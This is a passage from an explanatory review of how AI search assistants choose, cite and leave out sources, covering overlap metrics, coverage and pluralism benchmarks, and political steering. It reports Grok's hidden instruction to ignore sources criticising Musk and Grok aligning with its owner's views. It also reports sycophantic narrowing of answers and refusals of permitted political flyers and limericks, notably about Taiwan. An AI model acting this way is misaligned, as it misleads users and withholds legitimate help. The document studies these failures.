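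The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls and searched mostly for positions. Grok searched for nearly everything, including the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. Claude could still have learned the candidates' positions from training or from news articles that its other searches returned, but a voter who wanted to compare policies was relying on it having done so.

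The models' citations differed as well. About a quarter of GPT's went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's went to news, and some went to Wikipedia and polls. Claude almost never cited government or campaign sites. A campaign site gives the candidate's position accurately but leaves out the criticism, while a news story about the race may not mention the deadline for postal votes. States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested AI platforms in late 2025 and early 2026, also found that they were inconsistent in directing voters to official state sources.

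Each model also relied most on a different news outlet: GPT on the Associated Press, Claude on Yahoo (which republishes many other outlets' stories), Gemini on the public broadcaster PBS, and Grok on *The New York Times*. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that combines polls. Kalshi's prices reflect how likely bettors think an outcome is, and readers could easily mistake a 70% chance of winning for 70% of the vote.

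When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually had less than 10% of their sources in common. This figure is a Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists, so it is lower than many people would expect. Two lists of ten sources that share one contain 19 distinct sources, so their similarity is 1/19, or about 5%. If they share two, it is 2/18, or about 11%, so an overlap below 10% means that lists of this length share at most one source. Dividing the shared sources by the length of one list would give 10% and 20% instead, so overlap figures from different studies are not always comparable.

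Even products from one company can share few sources. Grossman and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.11 between the sources of AI Overviews and Gemini, and 0.06 for shopping keywords, although Google builds Overviews with a similar lightweight Gemini model. The average was lower than the similarity of either product to ordinary Google results. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, because two runs of the same system differed much less. Sources also vary by language. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found a similarity of 0.034 between the websites behind Google's Chinese and English AI answers, and 0.008 between those behind Google's English answers and the Chinese answers of Baidu, a Chinese search engine.

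Two assistants with few sources in common can still give the same answer, such as an election date that each takes from a different website. The Baidu study warns against treating sources and content as interchangeable. Overlap matters more for questions such as which issues dominate a race, where the choice of source can determine the answer.

### Pages read and pages cited

Most audits count only citations, because outsiders can see them. Strauss and colleagues also compared each search log with the text of the answer to measure the "attribution gap" between pages read and pages cited. The table gives the medians for each model family, calculated separately for each column.

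| Models | Pages in the log | Pages cited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-4o seems to have the smallest gap between the pages it reads and the pages it cites, but Strauss and colleagues think its logs omit pages that it read and didn't cite. If a model reads ten pages and cites two, and the company then removes the other eight from the log, the log will match the answer. The researchers found that 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its logs, which shouldn't happen if the logs are complete. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model may have learned some of those addresses in training.

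The Gemini figures may mislead in the other direction. Strauss and colleagues found no citation in 92% of its answers, but they counted only references within the text. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) notes that Gemini can also return a separate list of sources alongside the answer. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected answers through the products' own websites, as users would see them, and found about seven sources per Gemini answer. The 92% figure is therefore a poor guide to what Gemini's users see now.

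Readers lose nothing when a model leaves out a page that is irrelevant or repeats another. But a model could also read five pages, find that two contradict the other three, and cite only the three. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, and counting the uncited pages wouldn't reveal it either. Companies have some control over the gap between pages visited and pages cited. When Strauss and colleagues compared models on identical questions, the number of extra citations for each additional page visited ranged from 0.19 to 0.45.

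A cited page may contribute very little to an answer, so a long list of links is weak evidence that the answer drew on all of them. Zhang and colleagues scored how strongly each cited page showed up in the answer. The score rises when the answer refers to the page early, often and in many paragraphs, and when its wording is similar to the page's. Perplexity cited about 16 sources per prompt, with an average score of 0.06, while ChatGPT cited about 7, with an average of 0.27. Each source gets less space when there are more of them, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Perplexity cited a little over twice as many sources and their average score was less than a quarter of ChatGPT's. The score can also be high for a page the model barely used, if the page and the answer both repeat common facts.

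Links also tell readers little unless they click, and few do. Bridgman and Owen at McGill University asked low-cost versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. When the question mentioned only the topic, the share of responses that linked to a Canadian news site ranged from 29% for ChatGPT to 69% for Gemini, but the models named the outlet in only 1% to 16% of responses. When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, the models named it more often, from 74% of responses for Grok to 97% for Claude.

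Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving out the name is a design choice, since the models can clearly include it. This is partly right, but the comparison exaggerates how much a request for sources helps. A model can easily repeat the newspaper's name after reading "the Toronto Star's recent reporting" in the question. Links are a better test, because the model still has to find them. When asked this way, ChatGPT and Grok linked to Canadian news about twice as often, while Gemini and Claude linked to it no more often than before.

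An assistant can also cite a page accurately without crediting the people who did the reporting. In one check, Claude found facts from the *Toronto Star*'s story about a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall. It attributed them to *Toronto Life*, which had published them for free. A reader could follow the link and confirm the facts, but would not learn from Claude that the *Star* had reported the story. With web search off, the models showed at least some knowledge of earlier Canadian news in 74% of responses, and 92% of those responses mentioned no source.

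### A few large outlets and many obscure sites

Assistants cite a few outlets very often and thousands of websites once or twice. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and a few outlets received a disproportionate share of those. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Perplexity's cited the BBC most, and Google's cited the Indian site Indiatimes most.

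Models from the same company cited much the same outlets. Yang found that the cosine similarity between models' citation counts was 0.82 to 0.99 within a company and 0.11 to 0.58 between companies. The counts are totals over many questions, so two models can score close to 1 without citing the same article for the same question. Still, someone who wants a second opinion from different newsrooms would probably do better with another company's assistant.

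Minici and colleagues asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics over a week in May 2025 and compared the results with Google News. GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links as Google News (1,657 against 1,677), which makes the comparison fair, but from fewer than half as many websites (127 against 291). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used significantly fewer outlets per topic than Google News. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned only about half as many links as Google News, and its smaller number of outlets per topic could have been due to chance. All three models are now old, and a request for a list of articles is unlike most questions people ask an assistant.

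Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Twenty-five websites received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia led this group, which also prominently featured government sites and scientific publishers. Of all the websites cited, 59.1% appeared only once. An answer can therefore cite several well-known institutions alongside a site the reader has never come across.

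Some of these pages are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the text of 19,154 of the unique pages cited and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. It classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages were on the 25 most-cited websites.

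The 16% figure excludes about a quarter of the cited pages, including PDFs and videos, because the researchers couldn't collect their text. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts from before 2022, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat 16% as a lower bound.

AI-generated pages are a risk for selection because they are cheap to produce in large numbers, including for people who want assistants to cite them. If ten AI-written pages paraphrase one weak study, an assistant that retrieves them all may present the result as something many sources agree on. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, and some people may have used AI only to improve their own writing.

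### Political leaning and the choice of baseline

Yang found that models from all three companies cited left-leaning news outlets more than right-leaning ones, and rarely cited low-quality outlets. The measure of leaning is based on who shared each outlet's articles on Twitter, using accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records. An outlet scores −1 if Democrats do nearly all the sharing and +1 if Republicans do, and Yang called it left-leaning below −0.33. A left-leaning outlet is therefore one whose articles are shared mostly by Democrats, and its reporting may or may not favour them.

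Minici and colleagues seem to have found something different, but they compared the models with Google News, whereas Yang measured from a fixed midpoint between the parties. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, GPT-4o-Mini emphasised more factual and more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned slightly to the right of it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly to the left. Earlier audits that Yang cites found that Google's news results themselves lean left. If 60% of the links in Google News went to left-leaning outlets and 20% to right-leaning ones, a model with 50% and 20% would be to the right of Google News but still well to the left of the midpoint. Minici and colleagues also rated outlets differently from Yang, using the judgements of the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

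An assistant may cite one political side more often because more of the reliable outlets lean that way. Suppose raters consider 100 outlets reliable, of which 60 are shared mostly by Democrats, 20 mostly by Republicans, and 20 by both. A system that picked among them at random would cite left-leaning outlets three times as often as right-leaning ones, without using any political information. Whether this counts as a skew depends on the baseline, because the citations would match the supply of reliable outlets but not the balance of voters. People who distrust the raters will not accept the supply of reliable outlets as a baseline, because a political lean in the ratings would make a skewed selection look neutral. The supply can also change if left-leaning and right-leaning outlets block crawlers at different rates.

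The questions people ask can also affect which outlets an assistant cites. Yang's questions came from people trying out models on a public testing site, who may ask about different subjects from other users or phrase their questions differently. Yang's analysis adjusted for the topic, purpose and country of each question, but such adjustments can miss the difference between asking about "gun violence" and asking about "gun rights", which could bring up different outlets even in an even-handed system.

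The system may also favour some sources through its ranking or the model's choice of what to cite. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's AI products with ordinary Google results for the same queries and found some evidence of differences that supply can't easily explain. The AI products cited Google-owned websites, including YouTube, significantly more often. Google might be favouring its own sites, or YouTube's transcripts might be unusually easy for its models to read. The AI products also relied on less credible sources for sensitive queries, such as political ones. AI Overviews drew less on sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though it could still read them.

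A better test of the model's contribution would compare the pages it cited with all the candidates the search returned. Suppose half of the candidate outlets leaned left. If half of the cited outlets did too, the lean would have come from an earlier step. If 70% of them did, the model would have added to it. Outsiders can't run this test while companies remove uncited pages from their logs.

Complaints from users are unlikely to reveal that an assistant cites skewed or poor news sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which people saw two answers to the same question, both citing news, and chose the better one. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources significantly affected which answer they preferred. A company that uses such choices to improve its assistant would therefore learn little about whether its sources were skewed or poor.

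## What the written answer leaves out

An assistant that has found good pages still has to condense them. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries on five systems. Google's AI Overviews averaged 83 words and cited about seven sources. If each source were 1,000 words long, an Overview would be about 1% of their combined length and would have to leave out nearly everything in them.

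Conditions and warnings are easy to cut, because a sentence still reads well without them. An assistant can shorten "the supplement helped people under 40 sleep in one of two trials" to "the supplement helped people sleep", and a reader who sees only the shorter version can't tell that anything is missing. Huang and colleagues cite an audit of baby-care and pregnancy queries in which AI Overviews rarely included medical safeguards.

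Summaries tend to favour what their sources agree on. Suppose four of five pages call a supplement safe and the fifth reports liver damage in a few patients. A summary with room for one sentence on safety will probably call it safe and omit the liver damage. This is often sensible because the fifth page may well be wrong, but that page may also be the newest or the only one based on examining patients.

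Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, found a similar pull towards the typical in creative tasks. In one task, five small open models suggested uses for everyday objects. The models' responses closely matched an average of 35% of a reference set of human responses, while a fresh sample of human responses matched 89%. The gap was widest for the most unusual human responses. The models were not summarising sources, so this is only indirect evidence about search answers.

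Training may also allow a user to see more in a single answer, even if everyone then gets much the same answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examines the finding that models give less varied responses after the training that makes them helpful. It attributes most of the apparent loss of variety to the removal of irrelevant content and to longer responses, which combine material that the model would previously have spread over several.

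An answer can also include a fact but make it less prominent. "Seven trials found no benefit, though three did" and "three trials found a benefit, though seven did not" contain the same facts, but a hurried reader may remember only the half that comes first. Most of the measures described below would give the two sentences the same score.

### What *Answer Bubbles* measured

The five systems were GPT-4o-mini without web search, GPT-4o-mini with it, Perplexity's search running a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 queries on each of 11 topics from a public collection of Google searches.

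GPT-4o-mini hedged less when it could search. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of its answers without search and 1.5% with search, compared with 1.0% of AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues conclude that search systems write with more assurance than their sources warrant. However, they compared these answers with GPT-4o-mini's answers from memory, not with the hedging in the sources. A model has less reason to hedge about a fact it has just looked up, such as the date of a battle, than about one it is trying to recall. Words of certainty such as "always" were also rarer with search (0.7%) and in AI Overviews (0.5%) than without search (1.0%). The results are consistent with assistants dropping hedges from their sources, but don't establish that they do.

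To find out which sources the answers drew on, the researchers split each system's answers to 1,100 queries into single factual claims, about 16 per answer. They used a language model to estimate the probability that a passage in each cited page supported each claim. A page's score is that probability averaged over the claims. The mean score was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with search and 0.45 for AI Overviews.

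The score measures how much of the answer a cited page supports, so a score of 0.50 means that a typical cited page supported about half of the answer's claims. It doesn't measure how much of the page reached the answer, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. If an answer makes ten claims and a 5,000-word page supports all ten, the page scores 1, even if the answer leaves out hundreds of the page's facts. The share of the cited material that reached the answer could therefore be far less than half.

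AI Overviews may have scored lower only because they used more sources per answer, an average of 5.0 in this analysis compared with 2.7 for GPT-4o-mini.

Comparing kinds of source is more informative. The table shows how many percentage points each kind scored above or below the average source in the same answer.

| Kind of source | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
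| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Social media and forums | too few | −22.1 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |

An AI Overview that links to Reddit may therefore contain little that came from Reddit.

The effect of length comes partly from the scoring method, which uses the passage that best supports each claim. A long page has more passages that could match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all passages in a smaller sample, the deficit for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 in AI Overviews and disappeared in GPT-4o-mini. The forum deficit may have a similar cause if the forum pages were short, but it could also be because people on forums share experiences that are hard to turn into factual claims.

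Huang and colleagues did not judge whether the under-used sources deserved more space, and some may only have repeated the others. They also did not measure political slant or test whether readers noticed any of these differences. They ran the queries from one place in Illinois, and the queries dated from around 2018. They could not read every cited page, partly because of paywalls, and they did not have people check the automated scoring.

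### Refusing to answer

A refusal leaves out everything, but it is easy to notice, and the user can look elsewhere. Google produced no AI Overview for 42% of the queries in *Answer Bubbles*, though users would still have seen the ordinary links.

Selective refusals are harder to notice. Suppose an assistant will write the case for a policy but not the case against it. Supporters get what they asked for and have no reason to suspect anything, while opponents may think the assistant avoids the whole subject. Only someone who makes both requests can see the difference. Governments and owners order some refusals, but a company's general caution about sensitive subjects can have the same result.

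*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, describes a method for mapping which political views a model will express and which it refuses to. The range of views a model will express is separate from its average position. Two models can both average out at the political centre even if one will explain views from far left to far right and the other refuses all but moderate ones. A test that measures only the average position would not distinguish them.

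### Counting missing facts

Because an omission leaves nothing in the text to check, researchers start from the sources, list the facts that matter for the question and look for each one in the answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, used a simple formula:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant source facts that the answer includes}}{\text{all relevant source facts}}$$

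Suppose the retrieved pages contain ten relevant facts about the sleep supplement: the usual dose, three benefits, two trials that found no effect, three side effects and a warning for pregnant women. The answer gives the dose, the three benefits and two side effects. Its coverage is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, although everything in it is true. An answer that included the warning instead of the dose would also score 0.6. The formula counts every relevant fact equally, so a user would need the list of missing facts as well as the score to know whether the answer was safe to rely on.

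Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of doing the count. One splits the sources and the answer into atomic facts, statements that each make a single claim. "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two. A language model removes the irrelevant facts, then compares the remaining ones in pairs to see whether any statement in the answer implies them. With 50 source facts and 10 statements in the answer, this method needs 3,450 comparisons, because it also compares the source facts with each other to find duplicates. Judging each statement out of context also causes errors.

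Another method turns the texts into questions, such as "What is the usual dose?", and answers each question separately from each source and from the assistant's answer. If a source gives a dose and the assistant's answer doesn't, the dose counts as an omission. This takes fewer comparisons because it only compares answers to the same question. The simplest method gives a language model the user's question, the sources and the assistant's answer together, and asks it to list what the answer covers and leaves out.

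When the researchers checked 50 results by hand, the simplest method's output was fully correct in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for atomic facts. But its accuracy depended more on which language model ran it, and with long sources it sometimes failed to match the same fact when it was worded differently.

Dejl and colleagues then gave five open models 500 questions from Reddit, each with summaries of three web pages, and told the models to answer comprehensively. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 by the question method and 0.83 by the simplest method. The worst, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.66 and 0.73. The choice of method changed the score by about as much as the choice of model, so a figure such as "83% coverage" means little unless the reader knows the method. By either method, models told to be thorough left out roughly a sixth to a third of the relevant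 facts. A search product that aims for 80-word answers will probably leave out much more.

### Changing a fact in the source

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to detect omissions without searching the summary for the missing fact. They changed one fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "nearly two thirds", and kept the summary the same. A language model then calculated how probable the summary was given each version of the source. The change should make the summary less probable if it mentions the three quarters, but should make little difference if it leaves out the schools' performance.

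The calculation uses the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. If *S* is the summary, *X* the source and *X′* the altered source, then

$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X')$$

where ℓ is that average. Suppose it is −2.0 with the original source and −2.6 with the altered one. Then Δ is 0.6, which suggests that the summary includes the fact. If the second figure were −2.02, Δ would be only 0.02, which suggests an omission.

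The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included one chosen fact. Given a randomly picked summary with the fact and another without it, the method gave the one without it a higher omission score 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the scoring model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best older method they tried reached 64%. To get these results they averaged over up to three different changes to each fact.

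Much of this success came from sensitivity to wording, since rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also altered the probabilities. When the researchers subtracted that effect from the results for a single change, accuracy fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. Deleting the fact also worked about as well as replacing it. The method can therefore flag a possible omission, but it cannot yet reliably show that a particular answer left out a particular fact. An auditor would also need the pages that the assistant read, which companies often don't reveal.

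### Counting missing viewpoints

For questions that no list of facts would settle, researchers measure viewpoint coverage, the share of the distinct reasonable views that an answer presents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model "Overton-pluralistic" if it gives the whole range of reasonable responses. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public treats as acceptable at a given time.

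*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other matters of value. Each participant wrote down a view on three of the questions, voted on other people's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

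Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' average score was 0.39, so a typical answer represented about four in ten viewpoints. DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.42) and Gemma 3 lowest (0.35), and only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose to 0.69. Asking several assistants would therefore help, but even all eight together missed almost a third of the viewpoints.

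A perfect score of 1 may not be a sensible goal. The question about defunding the police produced 17 groups, and an answer that satisfied all of them would be long and tedious. People rated whether they felt represented, which is a stricter test than whether the answer included their view. Someone whose opinion gets one sentence and then a rebuttal might well give the answer a 2.

The ranking of models depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions and second worst on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 did worst on the political ones and best on the others. A company could truthfully advertise either model as the most pluralistic by reporting only the questions it did best on.

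Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the human raters, since surveys are slow and expensive. The resulting rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.88 on average, but each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model. On the political questions, the automated judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first of the eight models, while people ranked it seventh.

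*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the separate claims that people had made in online discussions. The models covered fewer of these claims when the user had revealed a belief during the conversation. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. People who state their opinion before asking a question may therefore see less of the other side than people who just ask.

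### Every view once, or views in proportion

An answer can present every view and still mislead about how common or well supported each one is. In the example of ten sleep trials, "some trials found a benefit and others did not" covers both results but omits that seven of the ten found no benefit. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* therefore uses a separate term, distributional pluralism, for a model whose answers match the distribution of answers in a particular population.

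Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated a second score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. In their gun-control example, participants fell into six groups. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six viewpoints, for an unweighted score of 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.66.

The two scores can differ far more than this. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each represented four of the eight viewpoints, but Claude's four were held by 7% of participants and Llama's four by 86%. Across the 60 questions, only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than an imaginary model that satisfied the largest group and nobody else on every question. This could mean that models neglect majority opinion. It could also be an effect of group size, because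 people in a large group vary more and may disagree about whether an answer speaks for them.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) reports that a model's reviews can cover nearly every aspect of a book that readers discuss without matching how often readers discuss each one. The study compared readers' and models' reviews of 100 books, sorting the sentences by the aspect of the book they discussed. When told to write as a different invented person each time, Gemini 2.5 touched on 98% of the aspects that readers had raised, but mentioned the rarer ones less often than readers did. Its reviews also combined aspects in much less varied ways, producing about 34% of the types of review that readers wrote, compared with 98% for a separate set of readers' reviews. These figures pool many reviews of each book, whereas someone who asks an assistant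 about a book reads only one answer, which will cover much less.

Which standard is better depends on the question. Someone who asks whether a supplement works needs to know where the balance of the evidence lies, and an answer that gives a weak study the same space as seven sound ones is skewed even if its coverage is complete. Someone trying to understand the debate over abortion may want the best argument for each position, however many people hold it. Proportion would be a poor guide for that question, because a view held by 4% of people would get one sentence in 25.

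Adding views does not always improve an answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting coverage together with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold or consider defensible. Suppose people hold four views on a question, and an answer presents six, including three of those four. Its coverage is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, but its validity is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. If only coverage were reported, a model could raise its score by inventing positions.

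### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies run their own tests of whether their models treat political sides equally. OpenAI published one in October 2025 and Anthropic published another in November. They had a commercial reason, because in July 2025 the White House had required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for using opaque methods and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "bias". It also objects that the tests cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives and don't measure what people think of the answers.

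Stray and colleagues propose that the neutral answer to a disputed question is one that people on both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and immigration, without knowing which model had written them. The ordinary answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick won more approval on average from the liberal side. Grok 4.1's answers did not, though they leaned in different directions on different issues.

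The researchers also had GPT 5.4 write answers with one short paragraph for each side. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the sides on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that simply agreed with the person rating them. People with opposed opinions can therefore often agree on what a good answer looks like.

Approval is a poor test for omissions, because people can't object to the absence of an argument they have never heard. Both sides of a carbon tax debate might approve of an answer that leaves out a third policy or an important study. Coverage has the opposite weakness, because it rises with each added view even if the answer becomes too long to read.

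Neither measure is the same as a lack of slant. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal has no slant but may satisfy nobody. In OvertonBench, the models that represented more viewpoints tended to be those that people in another study had judged more politically slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). *Coordinates of Capability* treats this as proof that pluralism and neutrality are different. The distinction makes sense, but the correlation comes from only seven models and could easily be due to chance.

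### Deciding what should have been included

All these methods need someone to decide what the answer should have included. Dejl and colleagues accept that no definitive list of required facts exists, so they treat a chosen set of texts as the standard. If those texts contain a false claim, an assistant loses points for leaving it out. If they all omit a side effect, an answer can get full marks without mentioning it. Karkehabadi and colleagues leave the choice of facts to whoever uses their method.

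Surveys leave the choice to the participants, which avoids relying on one researcher's judgement but ties the result to one population. OvertonBench found the views of English-speaking Americans, and the same questions would probably produce different groups in India or Brazil. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a view. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviewed 227 papers on language and found 15 different concepts in use, including values, stances, emotions and arguments. An answer that opposes gun control on the grounds of self-defence covers one of two views if a view is a stance for or against, but one of six if a view is an argument and people make six of them.

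Experts can identify omissions that others can't. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge a model's answers about their own papers. One question was how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The answer described a real test, in which 8 of 185 microphones had problems. The scientist called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main earlier test, from which the team had learned most about improving the array. The model's developer had also noticed that something important was missing, but needed the scientist to identify it. The scientists differed in which kinds of error mattered most to them.

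## Who can steer the selection on purpose

The company that runs an assistant has the most direct control over what the assistant selects, because it can change the model, the search system and the instructions. Governments can pass laws, pressure the company or censor the texts that models learn from. Advertisers can pay the company. People with no ties to the company can still publish pages and hope that assistants cite them.

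### Hidden instructions to Grok

Most assistants have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation and users don't normally see. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users would not see articles that accused Musk, Grok's owner, of spreading misinformation.

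Fortune (2025) reports that xAI let users review Grok's system prompts, and several people on X noticed the line. One of them, who uses the name Wyatt Walls, posted screenshots. According to VentureBeat, Walls also got Grok to briefly ignore the restriction and criticise both men, so the instruction did not fully control what the model wrote.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee used to work at OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). xAI reversed it after users complained.

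This account may well be true, but it means one employee could, without approval, change which sources Grok used for everyone. Users caught the change only because they could read the prompt. If xAI had removed the same articles from Grok's search results, or trained the model to avoid them, the prompt would have looked normal.

xAI changed the prompt again in July 2025, this time telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that users saw a political motive. An instruction this broad could affect answers on almost any news topic, but its effect on a single answer would be harder to spot than a missing accusation against Musk.

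Days later, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, the computer scientist Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow its owner. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted in a later post, Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since xAI had built it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company. xAI adjusted the prompt in response. If the explanation is right, Grok favoured its owner's views even though nobody had decided that it should, but the only evidence for this comes from xAI.

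Companies also steer selection openly. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, launched a chatbot in June that draws only on the 12,000 publishers it considers reliable. That excludes about two-thirds of the sources NewsGuard has rated. The company advertises this restriction, so people can decide whether to use the chatbot based on whether they trust the ratings.

### Refusals to criticise governments

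AP (2026) reported in July that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising China's leader, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or Thailand's king. The finding comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. One of the ten models the Board tested was Meta's.

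In March 2026, the Board sent the models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places and repeated each one five times. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or don't enforce them. When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the places that enforce these laws and 14% of requests about the others.

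The Board's researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where none of these laws applied to them. The Board argues that the models may therefore be spreading restrictions on speech to people in free countries. But some refusals could have been attempts to protect the user. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country, which suggests that the user might be there and risk arrest. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, and many refusals mentioned danger to the people involved.

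The results for opinions also fit this explanation. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time, whether or not the place enforced restrictive laws, so they were not simply avoiding criticism of repressive governments. When they did give one, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the place enforced such laws, often citing safety or legal risk.

Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with an average of 47.5% for Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% for Taiwan and an average of 7.5% for the same four countries. Concern for users doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, because people there can criticise the government freely. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything related to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

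The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The Board's figures are unclear on whether the models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, behaved differently from Google's Gemini models. The Board's text gives DeepSeek's two models refusal rates of 4% and 7% for the permissive places, while its table on Taiwan implies 0% and 1%. The numbers would match if the Board had swapped the names of the DeepSeek and Gemini models in either the text or the table.

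Users can't learn the cause of a refusal by asking the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and at least once added that it couldn't critique "any other political leader" either, but it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation was that it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused. It could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these.

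The US government has also tried to influence what models write. The White House has a neutrality requirement for contractors, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and considers the Board's findings a more real problem. Such a rule could deter a company from hiding an instruction like Grok's, but it could also push companies towards answers that please whichever officials decide what counts as a distortion.

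### Censored media and Chinese chatbots

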